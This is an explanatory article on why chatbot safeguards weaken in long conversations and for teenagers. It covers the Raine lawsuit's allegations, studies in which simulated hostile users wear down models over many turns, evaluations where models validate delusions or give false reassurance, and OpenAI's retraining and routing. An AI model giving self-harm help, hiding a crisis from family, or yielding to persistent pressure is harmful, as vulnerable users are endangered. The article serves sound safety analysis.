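# Keeping chatbot safeguards reliable in long conversations and for teenage users: the technical measures developers have proposed

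## How chatbot safeguards are built, and what OpenAI admitted in August 2025

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Anthropic makes a rival, Claude, and Character.AI runs a service on which people talk with invented characters. People use these products for homework and coding, and some also tell them about thoughts of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Developers have therefore built safeguards meant to stop chatbots from giving dangerous help and to direct people in trouble to someone who can step in.

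Developers have found it hard to make safeguards work reliably in conversations that run to hundreds of messages and for users under 18. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promised further protections for teenagers. On the same day, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company over his death.

### How a chatbot reads a conversation

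Every chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The model keeps no memory of the conversation between messages, so each time the user sends one, the surrounding software assembles a single document containing the developer's hidden instructions, then the earlier messages from both sides in order, then the new message. The model processes the whole document and writes its reply a fragment at a time. The software adds the reply to the document, and the process repeats with the user's next message. The document is called the context, and each message in it, whether from the user or the chatbot, is called a turn.

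The developer's instructions therefore make up a shrinking share of the model's context as a conversation grows. They may be most of it at the second turn, but by the four-hundredth, nearly all of it is the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. Since the model's basic skill is to continue a text in keeping with what came before, two hundred replies in the voice of an agreeable confidant make another such reply more likely. Contexts also have a maximum length, so when a chat exceeds it, the product must drop or condense the oldest messages.

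When a user opens a new chat, the context starts almost empty. If someone discloses a plan for suicide on Monday and starts a new chat on Tuesday, the model will have no information about the plan unless the product carries something over. ChatGPT's memory feature saves some details, such as a user's interests or age, and inserts them into later contexts.

### The layers of protection

The first safeguard is safety training. After the main training run, in which a model learns from general text, the developer trains it further by rewarding safe replies and penalising harmful ones. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. It had also trained them to refer users in crisis to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom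 and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. Because the models learn to make these referrals through training, anything that weakens the training can weaken the referrals too.

Developers can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the top of the context, in minutes without retraining the model. The model may still not follow it, and in a long chat, everything the user and chatbot have written since can weaken its effect.

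A classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot and usually smaller, that scores a message, an image or a whole chat, for example for the likelihood that it concerns self-harm. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer, the software may block the chatbot's reply before the user sees it or flag the conversation for attention. A lower threshold catches more real danger but also more harmless messages, such as a student's questions about a novel. In August 2025 OpenAI blocked replies that its classifiers identified as violating the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and for people who had not logged in. A classifier that scores each message on its own is not affected by the earlier messages in a long chat, but it also misses any danger that only those messages would reveal.

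Human reviewers can weigh that wider setting, but only in the few cases that reach them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence against others, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who planned to harm someone else. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. That autumn it introduced alerts to parents and extended human review to teenagers at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the alerts as rare and limited to what a parent or emergency responder needs to know.

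The last layer consists of ordinary product features, such as a banner with a hotline number, a reminder to take a break or a setting that closes the chatbot at night. A banner's wording usefully stays the same whatever the model writes, but something still has to trigger the banner.

Detecting a risk and acting on it are separate steps, and a system can fail at either. A classifier may give a dangerous message a low score, so that even the best review team never sees the chat. Or it may score the message correctly but pass the result to software that only records it, in which case a better classifier would not help. The model also has to do both steps within a single reply, and it can describe the danger accurately but still give help that it should have withheld.

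### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, talked with ChatGPT about suicide, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. OpenAI does not deny that the conversations took place and uses them in its defence. The two sides dispute what the conversations contained as a whole and whether they contributed to his death.

His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a defective product, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they write that their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began to confide in it that autumn. They allege that over several months the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a note. They also say that by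 March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with it, and that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The parents' lawyers write that OpenAI's moderation system, the classifiers that score messages and images, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation despite these flags. They also allege that the last photograph Adam sent, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

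Press accounts such as *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) take these figures from the complaint and add no independent support. In the passage giving the counts, the lawyers do not explain how they obtained the scores. They filed before OpenAI had to hand over any evidence, so they may have run the chats through the company's moderation tool themselves. If so, the scores would show how the tool rates the messages, but not what OpenAI's live systems recorded at the time. The 1,275 mentions are also hard to interpret, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline mentions suicide too.

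The threshold greatly affects how often a safeguard acts. By the lawyers' numbers, a rule that acted on scores above 50 percent would have been triggered 181 times in about seven months, but only 23 times if the threshold were 90 percent.

To show that OpenAI could have intervened, the parents say that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and "stop[s] the conversation". But in each example they give, the chatbot declines only one request, and in one it goes on to offer other help. These examples support the claim that OpenAI could have made the model refuse more firmly. They are weaker evidence that the company had a working way to end a chat with a person in distress, or that ending it would have been right.

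OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Claims Journal (2025) reported. They said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. The other main defence, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, was that Adam broke the terms of service, which forbid asking for advice on self-harm, and that this misuse contributed to the harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

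OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, said that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. A December update added that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed. Until the transcripts are public, outsiders cannot check either side's selection. The two main claims are compatible in any case, because a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline a hundred times and, in other replies, give that person help it should refuse.

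On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and paused all of them until a coordinating judge took over, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the merger, and the Raines opposed it. As of August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman had just approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and neither the allegations nor the defence had been tested at trial.

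Eight state governments also sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Oregon followed on 17 November, demanding stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

### OpenAI's post of 26 August 2025

OpenAI's post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises, but did not name Adam Raine. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

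OpenAI's second admission was that some content it meant to block had got through, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". That is a detection failure. The weakening of safeguards in long chats may also be one, but OpenAI's post does not specify whether the model stops detecting the danger or detects it and answers anyway.

The post describes a general tendency of the product, but it does not establish what went wrong in the Raine case, which concerns one teenager's chats. His parents describe thousands of chats over several months, so a fault that builds up within one long conversation could explain only part of what they allege. They blame OpenAI's design choices, including what they see as a contradiction in the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. In their reading, it told the model both to refuse self-harm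 requests and to assume that users mean well.

They also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. They write that the model scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in a test made up of separate, single questions. Such a test cannot show whether safeguards weaken after many turns, a decline that researchers have since measured directly.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model earlier that month, gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The post did not include the underlying rates, so the drop could be from about 40 percent to 30 or from about 4 percent to 3. GPT-5 was also trained with a new safety method, safe completion, which teaches a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of choosing between full help and refusal.

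The promises varied a good deal in firmness, as OpenAI's own wording makes plain:

| Subject | What OpenAI said it would do | Stage in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Keep safeguards reliable as messages accumulate | Work under way |
| Later chats | Respond appropriately in a new chat after someone has expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one | Research |
| Blocking | Adjust classifier thresholds so that protections trigger when they should | Work under way |
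| Other forms of distress | Update GPT-5 to calm and ground a person, such as someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep | Work under way |
| Emergency help | Offer one-click access to emergency services and local helplines in more countries | Planned, with local helplines begun in the US and Europe |
| Therapists | Connect people with licensed professionals before a crisis becomes acute | Exploring |
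| Friends and family | Make it easy to reach a saved contact, or let ChatGPT do so in severe cases if the user has opted in | Exploring |
| Teenagers | Set stronger limits on sensitive content and risky behaviour | In development, partly released |
| Parents | Provide controls that show parents more of how a teenager uses ChatGPT and let them shape it | "Soon" |
| A teenager's emergency contact | Let teenagers name a trusted person, with parental oversight | Exploring |

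OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks, in September 2025. Its promise about long conversations is much harder to verify than the existence of such a feature, because OpenAI did not say how often its safeguards had failed in long conversations or after how many messages they began to fail. OpenAI gave no figures when it reported new evaluation methods in February 2026 that simulate extended conversations about mental health, or when it wrote in April that it had strengthened ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs across long, high-stakes conversations.

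## How safety declines as a conversation grows

OpenAI has acknowledged this decline without giving figures, and outside researchers have tried to measure it. Their results depend heavily on what they count, because a long conversation can be riskier than a short one even if the chatbot never gets worse.

Suppose that a chatbot fails in 1 percent of its replies, at random, however long the conversation has run. The chance that it gives 100 replies without a failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, although the hundredth reply is exactly as safe as the first. If the failure rate instead climbs steadily from 1 percent at the first reply to 3 percent at the hundredth, the chance of at least one failure is about 87 percent. (In practice failures probably bunch together in certain conversations, which would lower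 both figures.)

If a chatbot's failure rate rises as a conversation grows, its developer can try to fix the specific cause of the rise. If the rate is constant, the developer can only make every reply safer or get people to talk less.

Researchers have to score replies at several points in a conversation to distinguish a decline in safety from the greater number of chances to fail in a longer conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) is a test in which users ask for medical guidance and say they intend to treat themselves. Of its 4,000 conversations, each with three user messages, 71.6 percent contained at least one unsafe reply. Among first replies, 26.4 percent were unsafe, and a constant rate at that level would already have produced about 60 percent. The better evidence of a decline is that 63.0 percent of second replies and 53.1 percent of third replies were unsafe. Part of this increase may come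 from the wording of the questions, since some kinds of follow-up drew unsafe replies far more often than others.

### A hostile user who does not give up

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tracked the decline much further into a conversation. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two fixed requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model, told to act as a persistent hostile user, wrote the later user messages. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

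The researchers measure a conversation's length by its depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. Depth 1 is the chatbot's first reply, depth 11 is its sixth, and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, the model wrote two alternative messages at every step, first as the chatbot and then as the user, so each conversation branched into a tree. Each tree had 2,048 branches by depth 11. Salmani and Lewis grew ten trees for each combination of model and request and scored every reply. Because the number of branches doubles with each message, they could not build full trees to depth 101, so they sampled 2,500 unbranched long conversations per combination instead. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

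| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Each rate is for a single point in the conversation, so the greater number of chances to fail in a longer conversation cannot explain the fall. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share dropped from 96 percent to 49 percent within six replies, then by less than 20 more points over the next 45. A test of a dozen messages would have caught most of the decline.

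Llama Guard also labelled the simulated user's messages, which became safer as the conversation went on. After depth 30 or 40, it rated about half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If the replies had depended only on the latest message, they should have improved. Salmani and Lewis infer that the earlier conversation was influencing the model, and that the model's own concessions may have made further ones more likely.

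The inference is reasonable but uncertain. A mild message can still pursue a harmful request. For example, once a chatbot has given part of a dangerous answer, a classifier may rate a polite request to continue as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that Llama Guard may also have marked down some acceptable replies because the conversation around them was hostile. They also did not test a long, harmless conversation ending in the same request, which would have isolated the effect of length. They accurately describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence.

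The test also differs from the situation that worries parents. The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, only two requests were tested, and a single classifier did all the scoring. Most importantly, the simulated user was trying to extract forbidden information. A distressed teenager may never ask for any, and the danger may be that the chatbot fails to detect warning signs.

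### Conversations about mental health

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, came closer to that situation. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients, with problems such as panic disorder, trauma or alcohol addiction, in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. Each conversation ended after 20 exchanges or at the first reply that crossed a boundary. Violations ranged from promising that everything would be fine to acting as the person's therapist or condoning self-harm.

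In one version, the patient followed a script that escalated whatever the chatbot wrote. The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3 percent of these conversations, after 9.21 exchanges on average. In the other version, GPT-5.2 looked for weak points in each reply and targeted them in the next message. About the same share of conversations failed, 88 percent, but the first failure came after 4.64 exchanges on average.

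These figures only partly show a slow drift. If every reply had a constant 10 percent chance of failure, about 88 percent of conversations would still fail within 20 exchanges, with the first failure at about the seventh on average. Under the fixed script, failures came later than that, which fits a rising risk, although the patients also became more demanding as the script went on. Under adaptive pressure, failures came earlier, so the risk was concentrated near the start.

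Promises of certainty made up 56.5 percent of the failures under the fixed script and 48.5 percent under adaptive pressure. Cheng and colleagues argue that such promises can feed a harmful cycle of reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety disorders. That is a real concern, but a much milder one than help with self-harm, and failures involving self-harm were comparatively rare. The same model, GPT-5.2, wrote the patients, planned the pressure and judged what counted as a failure. The researchers checked a sample of the results by hand, covering 20 of the patients.

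Human testers found a similar gap between short and long chats in commercial products. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the American nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab posed as teenagers with a range of mental health conditions and talked with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in the autumn of 2025. They used teen accounts where these existed. Claude had none because Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

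When a tester mentioned suicide or self-harm outright in a single message, the chatbots generally took it seriously and gave crisis line details. They did much worse in longer chats where symptoms emerged gradually. Meta AI raised the possibility of an eating disorder, then dropped it as soon as the tester denied it. Gemini repeatedly warned a tester who had gone two days without sleep, but offered an exam plan once the tester sounded cheerful. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT in October to handle distress better, and the testers found that it suggested talking to trusted adults more often but was no better at recognising conditions other than suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Claude did best, connecting scattered symptoms and becoming more insistent as they mounted, but the testers still judged all four products unsafe for emotional support.

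For this qualitative test, Common Sense Media published excerpts and expert judgments but no failure rates, so the test cannot show how fast safeguards weaken or after how many messages. Its short and long chats also differed in more than length. In the side-by-side example from ChatGPT, the tester disclosed self-harm plainly in the single message but only hinted at it in the longer chat, where the chatbot recommended products for concealing the signs. The less direct disclosure may have contributed to that response as much as the chat's length did.

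*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on length because it used real conversations and varied how much of each one the model could read. The chat logs came from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, linked to their use of chatbots. A model read up to 20 consecutive messages from a log and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 judged. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with earlier messages from the same log included. Where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of replies without the earlier messages and in 41.1 percent with 350 of them.

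The final stretch of conversation stays the same, so a more skilful or more aggressive user cannot explain the rise. However, only some logs had 350 earlier messages to add, so the two percentages come from partly different sets of conversations, and the self-harm material comes from only six people. GPT-5.4 failed by not discouraging self-harm, but with the short history, the judge scored none of its replies as facilitating it. The choice of model mattered more than the extra messages, since a November 2024 version of GPT-4o failed to discourage self-harm in 70 percent of replies even with the short history.

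Some models become safer as a conversation grows. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. An OpenAI model wrote the chatbot's side and increasingly went along with him. The team gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same 12 test messages. Human raters scored the risk of each reply from 0 to 3.

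GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew, and Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, however, did more to protect Lee when they had the full history. A plausible reason is that a model can infer much more about a person from 116 turns of mounting delusion than from a single strange message, provided that it treats those turns as signs of illness and does not simply continue in the same vein. The researchers collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and message, so the exact scores are less reliable than the split between the two groups.

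The decline in safety can also be uneven. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), most models alternated between recognising a user's delusions and failing to recognise them. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that replies to simulated children got worse mainly because the models fell back on stock refusals and offered less emotional support, with no general increase in harmful content. A test that looks only for harmful content would miss this decline.

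### Why safeguards weaken

A model's parameters, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout a conversation, even though OpenAI described the problem as safety training degrading. Only the context changes, so an explanation has to show how a longer context makes the same model behave less safely.

Safety may decline because developers train models mostly on short exchanges. Salmani and Lewis argue that safety training usually rewards a model for its answer to a single harmful request. Such training could make a model very good at refusing the first request but poor at refusing the tenth. Some results fit this explanation. In *TAF-MED*, one model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8 percent against 33.8 percent), but it later turned unsafe in 96.2 percent of the conversations it had begun safely, compared with 70.9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. The explanation is still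 a conjecture, because none of these researchers ran the direct test, which would be to train one model on short conversations and an otherwise identical model on long ones.

There is firmer evidence that early instructions lose influence. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which divides a fixed total among all the pieces of text in the context. If every piece got an equal share, the system prompt's part of the total would shrink as the conversation grew. Real models divide attention unequally, but *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that attention to the system prompt in part of Llama 2, an early open-weight model, still dropped sharply from turn to turn. The paper proposed this decay as a reason models drift from their instructions. The drift can be significant within eight rounds of conversation,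 according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which summarizes that research.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades inside a model. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states as the text went on. Any difference between the states had to come from the prompts. After *t* tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), the difference was roughly proportional to *t*^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference, and a hundred times as much leaves about 6 percent.

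Xiang also tested the cause by boosting the models' attention to the prompt. This stopped the fading in models at an early stage of training, and a mild boost made models follow instructions better, although it also made them echo the instructions in their replies. Researchers have therefore demonstrated the fading, at least in small models and over texts of about 2,000 tokens. Its role in safety failures is still a conjecture, because Xiang's prompts were ordinary sentences and not safety rules. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Nicholls and colleagues gave their models no system prompt of their own and GPT-4o still became much riskier.

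A model's own earlier replies may also contribute to the decline. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) showed that models make more mistakes on simple step-by-step tasks when their context contains their earlier mistakes. Letting a model read only the most recent turns improved its performance. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that leaving out the chatbot's earlier messages recovers much of the accuracy that models lose over several turns. The problem seems to be less frequent in everyday use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 150 real conversations and found that models relied too heavily on their past replies in roughly 14 percent of turns.

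These experiments measured accuracy, not safety. The nearest safety evidence comes from research on deliberate attacks. Anil and colleagues (2024), cited by Nicholls and colleagues, found that the more examples of a behaviour a model's context contains, the more likely the model is to behave that way. It is also unclear whether the remedies for lost accuracy would work for safety. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of past mistakes disappears when models reason at length before they answer. But when Moore and colleagues increased GPT-5.4's reasoning, they found no statistically clear change in its tendency to encourage delusions.

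A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies also does not easily explain why it first gives in. Nearly all the first replies in Salmani and Lewis's test were safe, so a model that only imitated itself would have kept refusing. The user's persistence probably explains why it did not. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models that had correctly declined to answer a medical question often gave in when the user kept suggesting wrong answers. For three of the more capable models, the rate of declining fell by 29.5 to 50 percentage points. The same models were much better at sticking to a correct answer than to a decision not to answer.

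Once a model has given an unsafe reply, it may not easily return to safe ones. In *TAF-MED*, 53.7 percent of the conversations that began with a safe reply turned unsafe at the next one, whereas only about 20 percent of those with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. An imbalance like this is enough to produce a decline. Suppose that a safe reply always has a 15 percent chance of being followed by an unsafe one, and an unsafe reply a 7 percent chance of being followed by a safe one. If 96 percent of first replies are safe, about 50 percent of sixth replies will be, and the share will eventually settle near 32 percent. These illustrative rates produce a curve very like the average in Salmani and Lewis's results, even though they don't change with the length of the conversation.

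Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of the model's own earlier replies by statistically holding constant the share of those replies that had shown the same behaviour. With 100 more messages in the context, the models' tendency to discourage harm still fell by about 4 percentage points and delusional replies rose by about 4, but there was no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm. Length therefore seems to have some effect of its own, which could come from instructions losing their influence, the build-up of the user's messages, or a shift in the model's internal state of the kind that other researchers have measured along what they call the "assistant axis".

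## Retraining ChatGPT and routing sensitive messages to other models

OpenAI changed ChatGPT in two ways in the autumn of 2025, while the causes of the decline were still uncertain. In late September it began testing a system that routes sensitive messages to a different model in the middle of a chat. On 3 October it replaced ChatGPT's default model with a retrained version of GPT-5. Both measures change the model that writes the reply but leave the context as it is, so the new model still has to process the earlier conversation, including any bad replies.

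### How OpenAI retrained GPT-5

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step cycle. The company first maps the kinds of harm that might arise and describes them in detailed guides, called taxonomies, which explain what marks a conversation as sensitive and what good and bad replies look like. It then measures the problem using test conversations, data from real chats and user research. Outside specialists in mental health and safety check the definitions. Next, OpenAI trains the model further and adjusts the product around it. Finally, it measures again to see whether the changes worked.

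The guides covered self-harm and suicide, severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that crowds out a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, some writing ideal replies to test messages and others rating different models' replies.

OpenAI's sample conversations show what it wanted the model to learn. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the fear, offers a short calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or doctor. In another, a user prefers chatbots to people, and the model answers that it is there to add to what other people give, not replace them.

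OpenAI did not disclose how many of its training examples were long conversations, so readers cannot tell from the update whether safeguards weaken in long conversations because developers train mostly on short ones.

### Safe completion

OpenAI had already trained the August version of GPT-5 with its safe completion method. The model may give a partial or general answer that leaves out unsafe detail, instead of having to choose between full help and refusal.

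Suppose someone asks how to open a locked front door without a key. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess whether the user is a tenant or a burglar, because full instructions would help either one and a refusal would not help the tenant. A model trained for safe completion can explain in general terms how the lock works and suggest calling the landlord or a locksmith, without explaining how to pick it. It has to assess what its answer would enable someone to do, which often doesn't require knowing who is asking.

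In a conversation about self-harm, the same approach lets a model withhold dangerous information while still responding to the person's distress and pointing to help. It may also suit long conversations, where a late request can look mild because the dangerous part came earlier. A model that checks its own answer may catch danger that a check on the request would miss. However, a user can still collect many partial answers over a long chat, each acceptable on its own, and put them together.

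A model could also look safe by refusing too much, so OpenAI tests for needless refusals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the company's tests, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI cautioned that some of the high scores for resisting manipulation achieved by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

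### What the October results measured

OpenAI published four main results on self-harm and suicide for the October update.

| Result | Conversations | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 91% of replies compliant, up from 77% | More than 1,000 hard test conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 |
| 52% fewer undesired replies | Hard test conversations, with 630 replies rated by clinicians | GPT-4o |
| An estimated 65% fewer non-compliant replies | Live ChatGPT traffic | ChatGPT before the new model and other recent safeguards |
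| Over 95% reliability | A new set of hard, long conversations | None given for this figure |

The first result comes from an automated evaluation of whether replies complied with OpenAI's guides. The share of failing replies fell from 23 percent to 9 percent, a cut of about 61 percent. That is close to the clinicians' 52 percent and the 65 percent from live traffic, but probably by coincidence, because the results are not close for the other two subjects. For psychosis and mania, compliance on the automated test rose from 27 to 92 percent, which means 89 percent fewer failures, whereas clinicians found only 39 percent fewer undesired replies. For emotional reliance, compliance rose from 50 to 97 percent, which means 94 percent fewer failures, whereas clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesired replies.

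The different baselines cannot explain why the clinicians found smaller reductions than OpenAI estimated, because they should have made the clinicians' reductions larger. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25 percent fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. In October, OpenAI estimated a further 65 percent reduction in live traffic for psychosis, mania and similar problems. If both percentages were on the same scale, the October model would have given about 74 percent fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o, nearly twice the reduction the clinicians found.

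A likelier explanation is that the clinicians and the automated grader applied different standards. OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the training pushed the model towards replies that the grader would accept. The clinicians used their own judgment, and they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of ratings. Their smaller figures probably better measure how much the replies improved on hard conversations, but they also compare two models on selected cases and are weak evidence about everyday use.

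OpenAI's choice of hard conversations also favours a newer model, because it looked for cases likely to draw bad replies, including ones that its existing models handled poorly. If two models each failed in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 50 of those failures were shared, a test made only from the first model's failures would score the first at zero and the second at 50 percent, even though they are equally safe overall. Selection could have widened the gap between 77 and 91 percent, though the estimate from live traffic suggests that it does not explain all of the October gain.

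OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, makes the 77 percent harder to interpret. It reports two self-harm tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent in conversations about a user's intent to self-harm, and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent for requests for instructions. Both August scores are above 77 percent, so no average of them could equal it. The two documents' scores for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance do match, apart from small differences in rounding.

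That match is informative because the addendum defines its measure narrowly. A judge model, which grades another model's replies, checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies forbid, so a cold or useless reply could pass. At least for those two subjects, compliance with what the company called "desired behavior" may therefore have meant only the absence of forbidden content.

OpenAI attributed the 65 percent figure from live traffic to the retrained model together with "additional safeguards", so part of it may come from routing or other product changes. The figure also depends on finding the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and small changes in how it detects them can noticeably alter the result.

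The result for long conversations is the most relevant to the August admission. OpenAI built the new test from realistic scenarios that it considered likely to produce failures, and its published comparison covers users asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide. It reported that the October model was safer in these conversations and that its safety held up better as they got longer. This is good evidence of progress on one serious kind of failure. It is weaker evidence about teenagers who never ask for instructions and whose warning signs the chatbot overlooks. OpenAI also did not explain whether "reliability" counted safe replies or whole conversations without a failure, and the difference would be large over 50 replies.

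### Routing sensitive messages

Retraining GPT-5 did not help people who chose to keep using GPT-4o, which many preferred for its warmer style. OpenAI addressed this with routing, in which software selects which of several models replies to a message. ChatGPT already used a router to send difficult questions to models that reason for longer, and in late September 2025 OpenAI began testing one for safety.

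Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, the system may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with extra care. It decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary. For example, a user might get a reply from GPT-4o about an essay, then one from a reasoning model after mentioning despair, and then one from GPT-4o again.

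A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it replies. OpenAI trains these models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they learn to try different approaches and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that reasoning helps the models follow its policies and resist attempts to get round them. In a long chat, the working may help by letting the model restate a rule immediately before replying, when the original instruction may be hundreds of turns back. This fits the evidence that early instructions lose influence, but OpenAI has not shown that it explains any gain. When Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, more reasoning did not clearly reduce its tendency to encourage delusions.

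The new model receives the conversation so far, including the old model's replies, which could limit the benefit of switching. When Nicholls and colleagues tested models on conversations in which another model had written the earlier replies, GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective and Gemini 3 Pro became riskier. A mid-chat switch can therefore work, depending on which model takes over.

The benefit of routing also depends on how many dangerous messages the router detects. If it catches 80 percent of them, and the replacement model fails a third as often as the original, failures drop by about 53 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, they drop by 20 percent. Turley did not explain how the system identifies sensitive messages or how much of the earlier conversation it considers. A router that read each message in isolation would miss a danger that built up gradually, and OpenAI has not published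 separate results for routing that would show how often this happens.

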